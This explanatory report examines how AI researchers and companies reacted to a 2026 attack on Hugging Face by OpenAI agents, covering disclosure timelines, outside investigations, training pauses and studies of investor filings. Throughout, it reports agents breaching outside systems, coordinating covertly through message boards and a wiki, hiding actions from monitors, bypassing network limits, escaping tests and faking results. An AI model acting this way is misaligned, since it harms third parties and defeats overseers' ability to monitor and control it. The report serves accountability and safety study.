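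The main alternative explanation to the attack is faster AI progress. Coxon told NPR that his concern came from seeing first-hand how quickly AI systems were improving. He told the *New York Times* that incidents such as the attack had increased his concern, but described his decision as "mostly a gradual emotional thing" that eventually "snapped". Hubinger also feared AI self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected.

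Andrew Curran, who comments on AI, dated the change in mood to June, before the attack. He wrote that his contacts at laboratories had started to see things differently as internal tests showed models becoming more persistent and capable, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. This is one person's impression of his acquaintances, published five months later, and hindsight could have affected it. It is still plausible, because laboratory staff see new models long before the public does.

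Anthropic's staff supplied more signatures in July than OpenAI's, and the best-known endorsements of Coxon in September. If the attack had been the main cause, OpenAI's staff might be expected to react most strongly, since their own company's agents carried it out. The difference weakens the case that the attack was the sole cause but doesn't refute it, because Anthropic may attract people who were already worried, and its own models had also taken unauthorised actions outside a test.

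Part of the apparent change came from a larger audience and a different choice of speakers. Palisade looked for people willing to testify, and Coxon's posts gave journalists good reason to call his colleagues. The number of news stories about frightened researchers would therefore have risen even if the researchers had been saying the same things as in spring. The most outspoken people were mostly those who already worried about AI, as Elmore would predict, but this selection of speakers would have produced the same result.

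Some statements were openly strategic. Coxon wrote that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made agreements between US laboratories to pace development "more viable". He was using the attack to argue for a policy, though he may also have been sincerely afraid of it. Alarm also became easier to express once leaders approved of it. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman quickly agreed. An employee who said the same a week later could have been speaking frankly for the first time or repeating the company's new position.

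The evidence therefore suggests that people who were already worried became more candid after the attack, at least at Anthropic, and that some people learned from it. It doesn't show how much of the field became more worried, because nearly everyone quoted had chosen to speak.

### Marketing and predictions nobody can test

Ghaffary notes that people have often dismissed predictions of catastrophe as a way for technology leaders to advertise how powerful their products are. Another version of this criticism is that the leaders want to look like the safest people to build AI, or to encourage regulation that benefits the biggest companies.

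Coxon anticipated the charge and wrote, "This is not a marketing stunt." He argued that executives who were exaggerating for effect would sound more alarmed in public than in private, and he had observed the opposite. This argument would be strong if outsiders could check it, but they have to trust his account of private conversations. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind instead encouraged viewers of her interview with Palisade to be suspicious of her, because a laboratory pays her.

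The marketing explanation fits some speakers better than others. A coordinated slowdown would restrain every company and could protect those already in the lead, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to help word the July letter. The explanation fits Coxon and Robinson less well, because they accused their own employers of carelessness while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. According to SMARTmania, Irving told Reuters that Amodei's proposal was too weak and that companies could stop on their own, a message a laboratory would be unlikely to want to spread. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but said the decision to speak was his alone. Hiring the firm shows that he planned the publicity, but it is not evidence that he was insincere.

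The Axios report is harder to classify. Calling a model too dangerous to release also suggests to investors that it is extremely powerful, and Mills mentions in the same article that an Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If the leaks were meant as advertising, they didn't obviously work. In premarket trading on the day of the report, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time, though a single day's price has many possible causes.

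MK reports that other critics call the warnings unscientific because nobody can test or falsify them. This is partly true of Hubinger's estimate. Humanity's survival over the next decade would not refute it, because he gave survival a chance of up to 90%. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped to investigate the attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Gwern's objection about near misses could be raised against this judgement.

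But researchers also made claims that others can check. Marks pointed to models from more than one developer that had already hacked out of test environments and into real companies. Hubinger said that Anthropic had no plan for controlling a system much more capable than people, a claim the company could refute by producing one. Forecasters can also be scored over many predictions, even when no single outcome proves them wrong.

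Coxon's claim that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone can be tested now, whether or not the belief is correct. The test would require an anonymous survey of a random sample of laboratory staff that lets them say the risk is negligible.

### The Cybernews poll and the missing baseline

The news site Cybernews polled AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026, when Robinson's essay was in the news. Playtech reports that the 103 participants had published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning, including some that had not been peer reviewed. Of the participants, 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America.

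When asked about the pace of frontier AI development, 39.2% of the researchers wanted it to slow down, 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, combines the first two groups to report that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. With about 100 answers, the combined 55% has a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way, even if the sample was random.

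About 30% of participants thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Yet even after months of headlines about AI agents, only 20.4% named misaligned AI, which pursues goals its designers did not intend, as the greatest danger of the next ten years. More chose human misuse (37.9%) or effects on society such as concentrated power and economic disruption (28.2%). Nearly half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

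The poll can't show whether the attack changed anyone's opinion, because Cybernews has no earlier results from the same questions. In a survey that Tech Brew (2025) reported in April, four in ten AI researchers said AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% said it should. A researcher who opposes maximum speed may still be content with the present pace, so the four in ten can't be compared with Cybernews's 55%. The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 differed from both in its answer options and its sample. Even with identical wording, a poll the size of Cybernews's couldn't establish a rise from 45% to 55%.

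No published survey appears to have asked AI researchers the same question before and after July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* has figures from before the incidents, but they cover people who work in national security. Of those surveyed, 61% thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe was at or above the level they would accept for the sake of US leadership in AI. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the lead author, said the loss-of-control incidents all happened after the survey closed and that she was sure they would have influenced the results.

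The anonymous survey of laboratory staff by AIWI and Coventry University was already open in June, so if the organisers kept the date of each response, they could compare answers from before and after the attack. But the two groups would be different people, and those who responded in August might have been more willing to talk. AIWI has promised not to compare companies, so its report won't show whether OpenAI's staff reacted differently from staff at other companies.

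## What AI companies disclosed and changed after the Hugging Face attack

Staff at AI companies spoke more bluntly after the attack, but their employers controlled access to most of the facts. A company's candour about incidents is in one way easier to measure than a researcher's, because incidents have dates. A company that knows about an incident and delays reporting it without good reason is being less than candid. The companies also announced pauses, rules and proposals, which are harder to judge because outsiders have checked very few of them.

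### How long companies took to tell

The time a company takes to notice an incident it is responsible for reflects the quality of its monitoring. Any further delay in telling the people affected, or the public, reflects its candour, although the company may need some of that time to find out what happened.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company knew | When it told those affected | When the public learned | How it came out |
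|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 19–20 July, with warning signs from May | 20 July | 21 July | OpenAI came forward after Hugging Face had reported an attack by an unknown party |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | Unclear | 10 September | 24 September | Australia's prime minister revealed it |
| OpenAI: German programmers' wiki | 11 May–22 June 2026 | Weeks before 4 September | Unclear | 4 September | Outside researchers and Reuters exposed it |
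| OpenAI: six smaller incidents | From October 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | 16 September | OpenAI came forward |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April 2026 | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July | Anthropic came forward |
| Meta: a smaller case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | By early September | Meta reported it |
| Google: one case | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed it after a press report |

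OpenAI's disclosure of its agents' connection to the Hugging Face attack looks prompt if measured from when the company discovered that connection. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an alert on 19 July led staff to suspicious activity inside the company. They found evidence of the connection the next day and told Hugging Face, and OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

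Some OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble well before the attack. Around 26 May an internal team noticed agents leaving one another messages and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June responders traced an alert to the same hacking test that later led to the attack, and on-call staff advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal system as administrators. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. It didn't tell the public about the earliest signs until August.

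OpenAI wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the messages were. If so, the delay was mainly a failure to pass on and understand information rather than a decision to hide it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) based its account of the missed signs on OpenAI's report, so the company eventually published embarrassing facts about itself.

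OpenAI was much quicker to report the software vulnerability the agents had used. It told the software's developer on 6 July, the day after finding the compromised system. Computer security has a well-established norm of privately warning developers about flaws so they can fix them. No comparable norm existed for agents that had started to cooperate against their instructions, and OpenAI's staff had no agreed rule about whom to tell.

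Hugging Face's own announcement also made it harder for OpenAI to stay silent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. When the two companies compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face's investigation had already turned up the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face might therefore have identified OpenAI anyway, so OpenAI's disclosure is weaker evidence of candour than it would be if the company could have kept its role secret.

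The Medicare case had the longest known delay before a company told the organisation affected. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* reports that OpenAI's agents accessed public and non-public files on a portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and that OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency. This figure doesn't show how candid OpenAI was unless we also know when it discovered the breach. OpenAI told the agency within a day if it found out on 9 September, but waited 83 days if it found out on 19 June. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public two weeks after OpenAI notified the agency.

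Altman admitted that OpenAI had not been as fast as it would have liked. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* quotes him explaining that OpenAI was balancing transparency against the need to understand "petabytes of agent activity logs" and work with the organisations affected. The size of the logs is a good reason to publish a full account late, but a weaker reason to delay a short warning to an agency whose files an AI agent has opened, because the agency could start its own checks at once.

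### When more candour means a longer average delay

A company that starts admitting old incidents can look worse when judged by its average disclosure delay. Suppose it has three incidents in a year, discloses two after five days each and hides the third. Its average delay is five days. If it discloses the third after 300 days, the average rises to about 103 days, even though the company has become more candid.

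OpenAI disclosed six incidents on 16 September. The earliest dated back to October, about 11 months before, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. In these incidents, models hid mistakes, invented data and uploaded files to public websites, among other things. A fairer measure of candour would group incidents by the date the company learned of them and count how many it published within, say, 30 days. Outsiders can't calculate this without the company's internal log, because they don't know how many incidents remain secret.

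On the same day, OpenAI announced a new process that lets any employee flag a suspected incident. It said it would publish incidents that were ready for disclosure within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation within 12. More complex cases, particularly those involving third parties, could take longer. The attack on Hugging Face and the Medicare breach both involved third parties, so the new process might not have set a firm deadline for either.

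The process had an early test four days later, on 20 September, when an agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had reported this by 25 September, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). That is within six business days, but one case doesn't show that OpenAI consistently reports incidents this quickly.

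### Whether one disclosure prompted others

Anthropic said that the Hugging Face attack prompted a review, which found three occasions on which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems from misconfigured tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and that the tests dated back to April. Unless someone at Anthropic already knew about the breaches, most of the delay before disclosure was the time it took to notice them.

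Admitting a breach is also less risky when a rival has just admitted a bigger one, so Kuran's model may apply to companies as well as people. Anthropic's review can't show whether the company acted for this reason or from a sincere wish to check, because either motive would lead it to search and publish.

Several of the incidents disclosed between July and September had happened the previous autumn or in spring, so the increase in announcements came partly from companies searching for old incidents. OpenAI, for example, reviewed millions of past runs with monitoring methods it had improved since the attack. Incidents may also have become more common as models improved, but a count of announcements can't show this.

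In late August, the outside researchers Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd and two colleagues also looked for traces of agents using public websites to communicate. They found more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki, an almost abandoned German site for programmers, according to Eastern Eye's *What happens when AI agents learn to hide from humans?*. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that at the peak, the site's administrator was deleting about 100 pages a day while the agents were making about 400.

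Reuters reported on 4 September that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged staff from investigating it, and said it couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it had not seen before publication. It later acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident" and accepted that it had to change how it reported such behaviour, according to Centrum.cz's *AI Agenti od OpenAI řádili na německé wiki*. The new disclosure process followed within two weeks of the Reuters story, so it may have been prompted more by the exposure than by the original attack.

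Mills (2026) reported on 26 September, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Most were not public and were not known to have caused tangible harm, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026).

The number may overstate the problem, because companies run their models hundreds of thousands of times and some tests deliberately provoke misbehaviour. If agents misbehaved in 5% of 400,000 runs, there would be 20,000 incidents. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs of one test, but the model couldn't complete the task any other way. A useful count would separate such tests from cases where an agent reached somebody else's system.

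Companies and outsiders also disagree about what counts as an incident. On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had interacted in unexpected ways with several US government websites, including two belonging to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but it did not consider any of these actions breaches. A company that defines incidents narrowly can meet every disclosure deadline without reporting cases that others would want to know about.

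### What METR and Redwood were allowed to see

OpenAI gave outsiders unusually detailed access to the records of the attack, but the access covered only a limited part of what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

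At first OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, including some they already had. These came from a simple search for any agent that had used the main message board. To test how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to its author. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board, though parts of many transcripts were missing.

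Their account of what agents did during the attack is therefore fairly reliable. Its one important weakness is that the investigators relied on AI agents to search and summarise the transcripts, which were too long for three people to read. The investigators' agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. Wijk said this AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

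OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore could not examine the message boards that agents had used in training since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators' remit did not cover whether staff responded properly to the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, although both fell within the period, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the response.

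The investigators also couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR's standard for a serious investigation includes running the models and analysing their training data. By that standard, METR could describe the agents' behaviour well but couldn't establish how training had produced it. The cause matters beyond this attack because METR had already documented 44 cases in which developers' agents had defied their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results.

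OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR said that, except where the report noted otherwise, OpenAI had made no redactions that mattered to METR's conclusions. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. They wrote that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing, but they stood by their conclusions. This supports the earlier worry, which motivated the proposal for a neutral release board, that auditors who depend on a company for access may be less candid.

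In January 2025, the Trump administration cut the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US public body that investigated major cybersecurity incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman, complained that he couldn't tell whether the attack was unprecedented because companies still reported such incidents voluntarily.

### Pauses and a shelved model

The changes the companies announced are not equally binding. Written rules already apply to staff, unlike promises about what a company will do later. A company can end a temporary measure whenever it chooses. A change counts as a verified practice only when someone independent has seen it working.

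| Announced change | Type | Status by late November 2026 | Known outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pauses | Temporary measure | Ended | None |
| OpenAI's September pause | Temporary measure | Unclear whether it had ended | None |
| Anthropic's pauses and training delay | Temporary measure | Unclear which, if any, continued | None |
| OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Temporary measure | No October release | Anyone can see that it isn't on sale, but not why |
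| OpenAI's disclosure deadlines | Written rule | Announced on 16 September | Possible only where an incident's dates are public |
| OpenAI's monitoring of its agents | Written rule, partly verified | Being expanded | METR and Redwood tested an earlier version |
| Outside evaluators inside companies | Promise | One pilot finished at OpenAI | The evaluators described the pilot |
| Safety cases | Call for a promise | No shared standard | Nothing to check yet |
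| Common limits on AI development | Call for a promise | No agreement, limit or start date | Nothing to check yet |

OpenAI stopped the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped training and using the model mainly responsible for the attack. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a broader two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts) for models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

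In September OpenAI stopped all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, because of the incident on 20 September in which the agent contacted a chatbot. According to Tom's Hardware, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic kill switch failed, and the training run continued for another two and a half hours before engineers stopped it by hand.

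The incident tested a rule OpenAI had published in August, which had improved detection but had not yet reliably changed how staff responded. OpenAI's monitoring system was supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes, and it did. Staff were then expected to pause the activity if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. By OpenAI's own timing, they took much longer.

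OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards and better-aligned models. It published no criteria for deciding this, so outsiders couldn't judge whether it had resumed too soon. A company can also pause one kind of training while continuing others, and only someone with access to its computers could confirm what had stopped.

Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In November a spokesperson told Mills that the company had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security. These measures interrupted or delayed Anthropic's work, but the public knows about them only from Anthropic.

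OpenAI's choice not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned was probably the most expensive known decision. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), also citing the *Wall Street Journal*, adds that it had performed worse on safety tests. The decision is better evidence of changed conduct than a new testing policy, because a rule that only required testing would have permitted the release. Still, shelving a product doesn't prevent staff from using the model internally, and an internal model led the attack on Hugging Face.

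### Outside evaluators and tested safeguards

OpenAI's trial of embedded evaluators comes closest to verified practice. Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work inside a company and examine its systems directly. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to study how OpenAI monitored its own agents, separately from their investigation of the attack.

METR's evaluators had access to code, documents and some technical staff, but they had to work on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that they estimated only about 75% to 94% of the internal traffic from OpenAI's more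 powerful agents was eligible for monitoring.

OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs, so the pilot confirmed only that there had been a problem. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October, more than ten weeks after the visit ended. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and this time the evaluators couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, though they expected more transparency in future.

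In September both Anthropic and OpenAI promised to allow embedded evaluators, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). OpenAI's pilot had already finished by then, so the promise can't have caused it. Companies' main objection is that evaluators might take secrets to rivals. Keeping evaluators' work on company devices reduces that risk, but a company that also controls what they publish can hide its failures too.

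### Safety cases and common limits

In November Altman called for developers to agree on how to evaluate the most capable models and to challenge the safety case for each one by the time anyone first uses it. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Challenging it means looking for gaps in the argument as well as faults in the model. The timing matters because a rule that applied only at public release would not have covered the internal model that attacked Hugging Face.

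Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Altman connected the idea to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies had signed with President Trump on 29 September. The companies committed to developing safety standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Altman's call created no new duty, even for OpenAI.

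He was supporting a proposal that Pachocki had published on 22 November. Pachocki wanted developers to agree on limits that no one would cross until researchers could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) describes his suggested yardstick, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. For a text of N tokens (words or parts of words), it is

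perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options each time. Better predictions give a lower number.

OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code. Exame reports values of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki thinks new capabilities may appear at 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they would be. That range, which is an extrapolation and not his proposed limit, corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 if these are natural logarithms.

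A common measure would be useful because a limit has to apply before a model shows dangerous behaviour. But a perplexity score measured on one company's code can't be compared with one measured on another company's data. Further training can also make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured after the first stage, so a company could comply with the limit while building a more dangerous system. Pachocki therefore wants several measures and shared evaluation standards.

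He also wants developers to agree on what they must achieve before moving past a limit, such as finding an alternative to monitoring models by reading their written reasoning. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* notes that he didn't name the first limit or say when it should take effect. Exame adds that the essay announced no agreement between companies or rule in force.

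### New models in the same months

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, eight days after publishing its technical report on the attack. The German wiki case became public the next day, and OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach a week later. Customers and officials judging the launch were therefore unaware of at least one incident that OpenAI officials already knew about.

Three days after the launch, Pachocki published his earlier essay calling for caution. The same day, OpenAI reported that its researchers were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on 22 September, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), ten days after Amodei called for slower progress.

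OpenAI's technical report gives a safety argument for continuing to sell models while restricting research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face lacked the safeguards in OpenAI's products, and the main model was a prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI later tested how readily a model attacked infrastructure during the hacking test, and found that ChatGPT's usual setup and instructions could reduce such attacks more than a hundredfold. If the result holds up, releasing a product with these safeguards can be safer than testing a stronger model without them. But OpenAI ran the test itself, and its outside evaluators had found flaws in other production safeguards.

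Competition gives companies another reason to continue, because a laboratory that stops alone may lose customers and staff while its rivals build the same systems. Pachocki and Amodei therefore want coordinated restraint. In February Anthropic had already narrowed its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over its rivals, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, thinks protecting the public requires weakening these competitive incentives. She told Mother Jones in July that the existing system was "deeply insufficient".

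The launches show that neither company treated its own warnings as a reason to stop all releases. Their calls for restraint may still have been sincere, since a company can want everyone to slow down but refuse to do so alone. By late November, OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra was the clearest known case of safety concerns keeping a finished model off the market.

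## What company records show across many incidents

The dismissals at Google and the attack on Hugging Face are well known partly because people reacted to them. Incidents that change nothing seldom become famous, so studying only famous cases makes reactions look more common than they are. To learn how often companies respond, researchers need to start from a long list of incidents that includes obscure ones.

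### Matching incidents to warnings for investors

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared thousands of AI incidents with the documents that companies file with the SEC, the US financial regulator. Registered companies must describe their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important, and can be liable for misleading statements.

The researchers gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and identified the companies that provided or used each AI system. In 6,771 of the incidents, none of those companies filed with the SEC. Another 329 lacked a suitable filing either before or after the event, which left 1,901 incidents. The 18,229 filings came from 328 companies and included 3,334 annual reports, 7,604 quarterly reports and 7,291 notices of current events.

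Allmendinger and colleagues matched the two sets by sorting incidents and warnings into the same 24 types of risk, such as discrimination, security vulnerabilities, and false or misleading information. For each incident, they then checked whether the company's filings had mentioned that type of risk beforehand and whether its next regular report did. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of risk beforehand and did so again afterwards. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Alphabet did not mention that type of risk before or after the incident.

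| Outcome | Risk type disclosed before | Risk type disclosed after | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered | Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| Eventually disclosed | No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| Missed | No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did the main coding, and a smaller Claude model independently coded samples. Opus agreed closely with a human coder, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 on 100 incidents and 0.89 on 100 passages from filings (1 would be perfect agreement). Allmendinger and colleagues also had two models check 94 covered incidents, and each found that 89 had a company warning describing the kind of harm that occurred. But nearly half of those warnings were very general. For example, Microsoft's sentence "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as covering an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up.

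### How often an incident was followed by disclosure

In 852 cases, the company had already disclosed the type of risk, so it had no new category to add. In 99 of the other 1,049 cases (9.4%), the company disclosed that type of risk afterwards.

Incidents probably did not cause all 99 of these disclosures. In 23 cases the company reported the incident itself, but in the other 76 it only began to mention the general type of risk, which it might have done anyway. If a company has not yet mentioned 15 types of risk and adds three of them a year for reasons unrelated to incidents, it has about a 5% chance of adding a particular type in any quarter. If all companies behaved this way, disclosures would follow about 52 of the 1,049 incidents within three months by coincidence.

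Companies were adding risks to their disclosures quickly. Of the 99 incidents, 63 began in 2023 or 2024, when Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft were all widening the range of AI risks they disclosed. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases of a company disclosing a type of risk for the first time. Of these, 94% came in 2023 or later, and only 6% came within a year of an incident of that type at the same company. The release of ChatGPT seems to have changed what companies told investors more than their own incidents did.

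The count may also miss slow reactions because it covers only the next regular report, often a quarterly one. A company that waited for its annual report to add a warning could be counted as having missed the risk.

Companies that had already disclosed a risk rarely became more specific about it after an incident. Of the 845 incidents covered by an existing warning, companies left the warning unchanged after 378 and made only general wording changes after 368. They added detail about the type of risk in 66 cases. In 23 cases, or 1.2% of all 1,901 incidents, they revised the warning to refer to the product, technology or harm involved. In the remaining 10, they reported the incident itself.

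After a fatal crash, Tesla made one of these revisions in July 2022, naming its Full Self-Driving feature. Meta's response to an April 2026 failure was more typical. Hackers had tricked its AI support assistant into giving them control of Instagram accounts, including that of the Obama White House. Meta had warned investors about this type of attack in January. It later added AI agents to the warning, but didn't acknowledge that such an attack had happened.

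### Why investor filings are a narrow measure of candour

Filings contain only part of what a company says, and the rules don't require it to report every harm it knows about. Alphabet, for example, can leave out a misleading AI-generated image in its search results because the effect on its revenue is negligible. Amazon had disclosed the relevant type of risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. These low counts may reflect the size of the companies' other businesses more than any wish to hide failures.

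Disclosure also varies with the kind of harm. Companies never disclosed the risk type in 33% of system failures, such as crashes and security breaches, compared with 98% of what Allmendinger and colleagues call social system harms, such as disinformation and damage to the supply of news. Unlike a crash victim, a public that is slightly worse informed usually can't sue. The researchers conclude that filings record the risks companies face and leave out harms that others bear. But they didn't measure what the incidents cost, so they can't tell whether companies that gave no warning faced no financial risk or failed to disclose one.

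A company can also add a warning without being candid. If hackers have already tricked its software, writing that they "may" do so can mislead investors more than saying nothing. The SEC has settled charges of this kind with Facebook, Yahoo's successor Altaba and the publisher Pearson.

The sample also leaves out some of the most relevant companies. OpenAI was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet, but it was private and had no filings to compare. Anthropic was missing for the same reason, but its shares have since begun trading, so a later study could include it.

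Even a perfect record of company filings would be weak evidence of individual researchers' candour. A Google engineer could publish a frank paper on Gemini's failures while Alphabet's annual report stayed the same, or become afraid to mention those failures in the same year that Alphabet added a warning about chatbots.

### Public responses outside filings

Companies can also respond to an incident in a blog post or a press statement. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, looked for such responses in the AI Incident Database, which collects news reports about harm or near harm involving AI. In March 2025 the database held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. Only 48 of the incidents (5%) had a formal response, meaning a public, official acknowledgement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for the system.

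The editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so the 5% may understate how often companies replied to earlier incidents. Among incidents added since then, the figure was 5.8%. That figure still includes only responses that somebody submitted and an editor tagged, so it would miss an apology on a company's own website if nobody sent in the page.

| What counts as a reaction | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
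| The next filing mentions a type of risk that earlier ones did not | 99 of 1,049 | 9.4% |
| The company reports the incident in a filing | 33 of 1,901 | 1.7% |
| The company revises an existing warning to refer to the product, technology or harm | 23 of 1,901 | 1.2% |
| The database contains a formal public response | 48 of 962 | 5.0% |

All four shares are small, although the first three come from the same study and share its weaknesses.

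Richards and colleagues found no pattern of companies responding more often when it was clear who was responsible, though they had expected one. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew few formal responses or none, while deepfakes by unknown makers produced the strongest demands for new laws. They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI received more substantial responses, such as a formal investigation, while individual users got a blog post. The study covers only 48 cases, from a database that depends on what journalists choose to cover, so its findings offer clues about when companies respond but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

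### Seventeen events in autonomous driving

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the average monthly number of self-driving car incidents in the AI Incident Database in the six months before and after each of 17 events. The events were three fatal crashes, eight regulatory actions, three company decisions and three new deployments. The paper expressed the monthly numbers in standard deviations from their average. None of the 17 differences was statistically significant.

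Testing 17 events instead of one raises the chance of a false alarm, meaning a significant result for an event that had no effect. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had changed, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. If none of the 17 events had any effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95^17, or about 58%.

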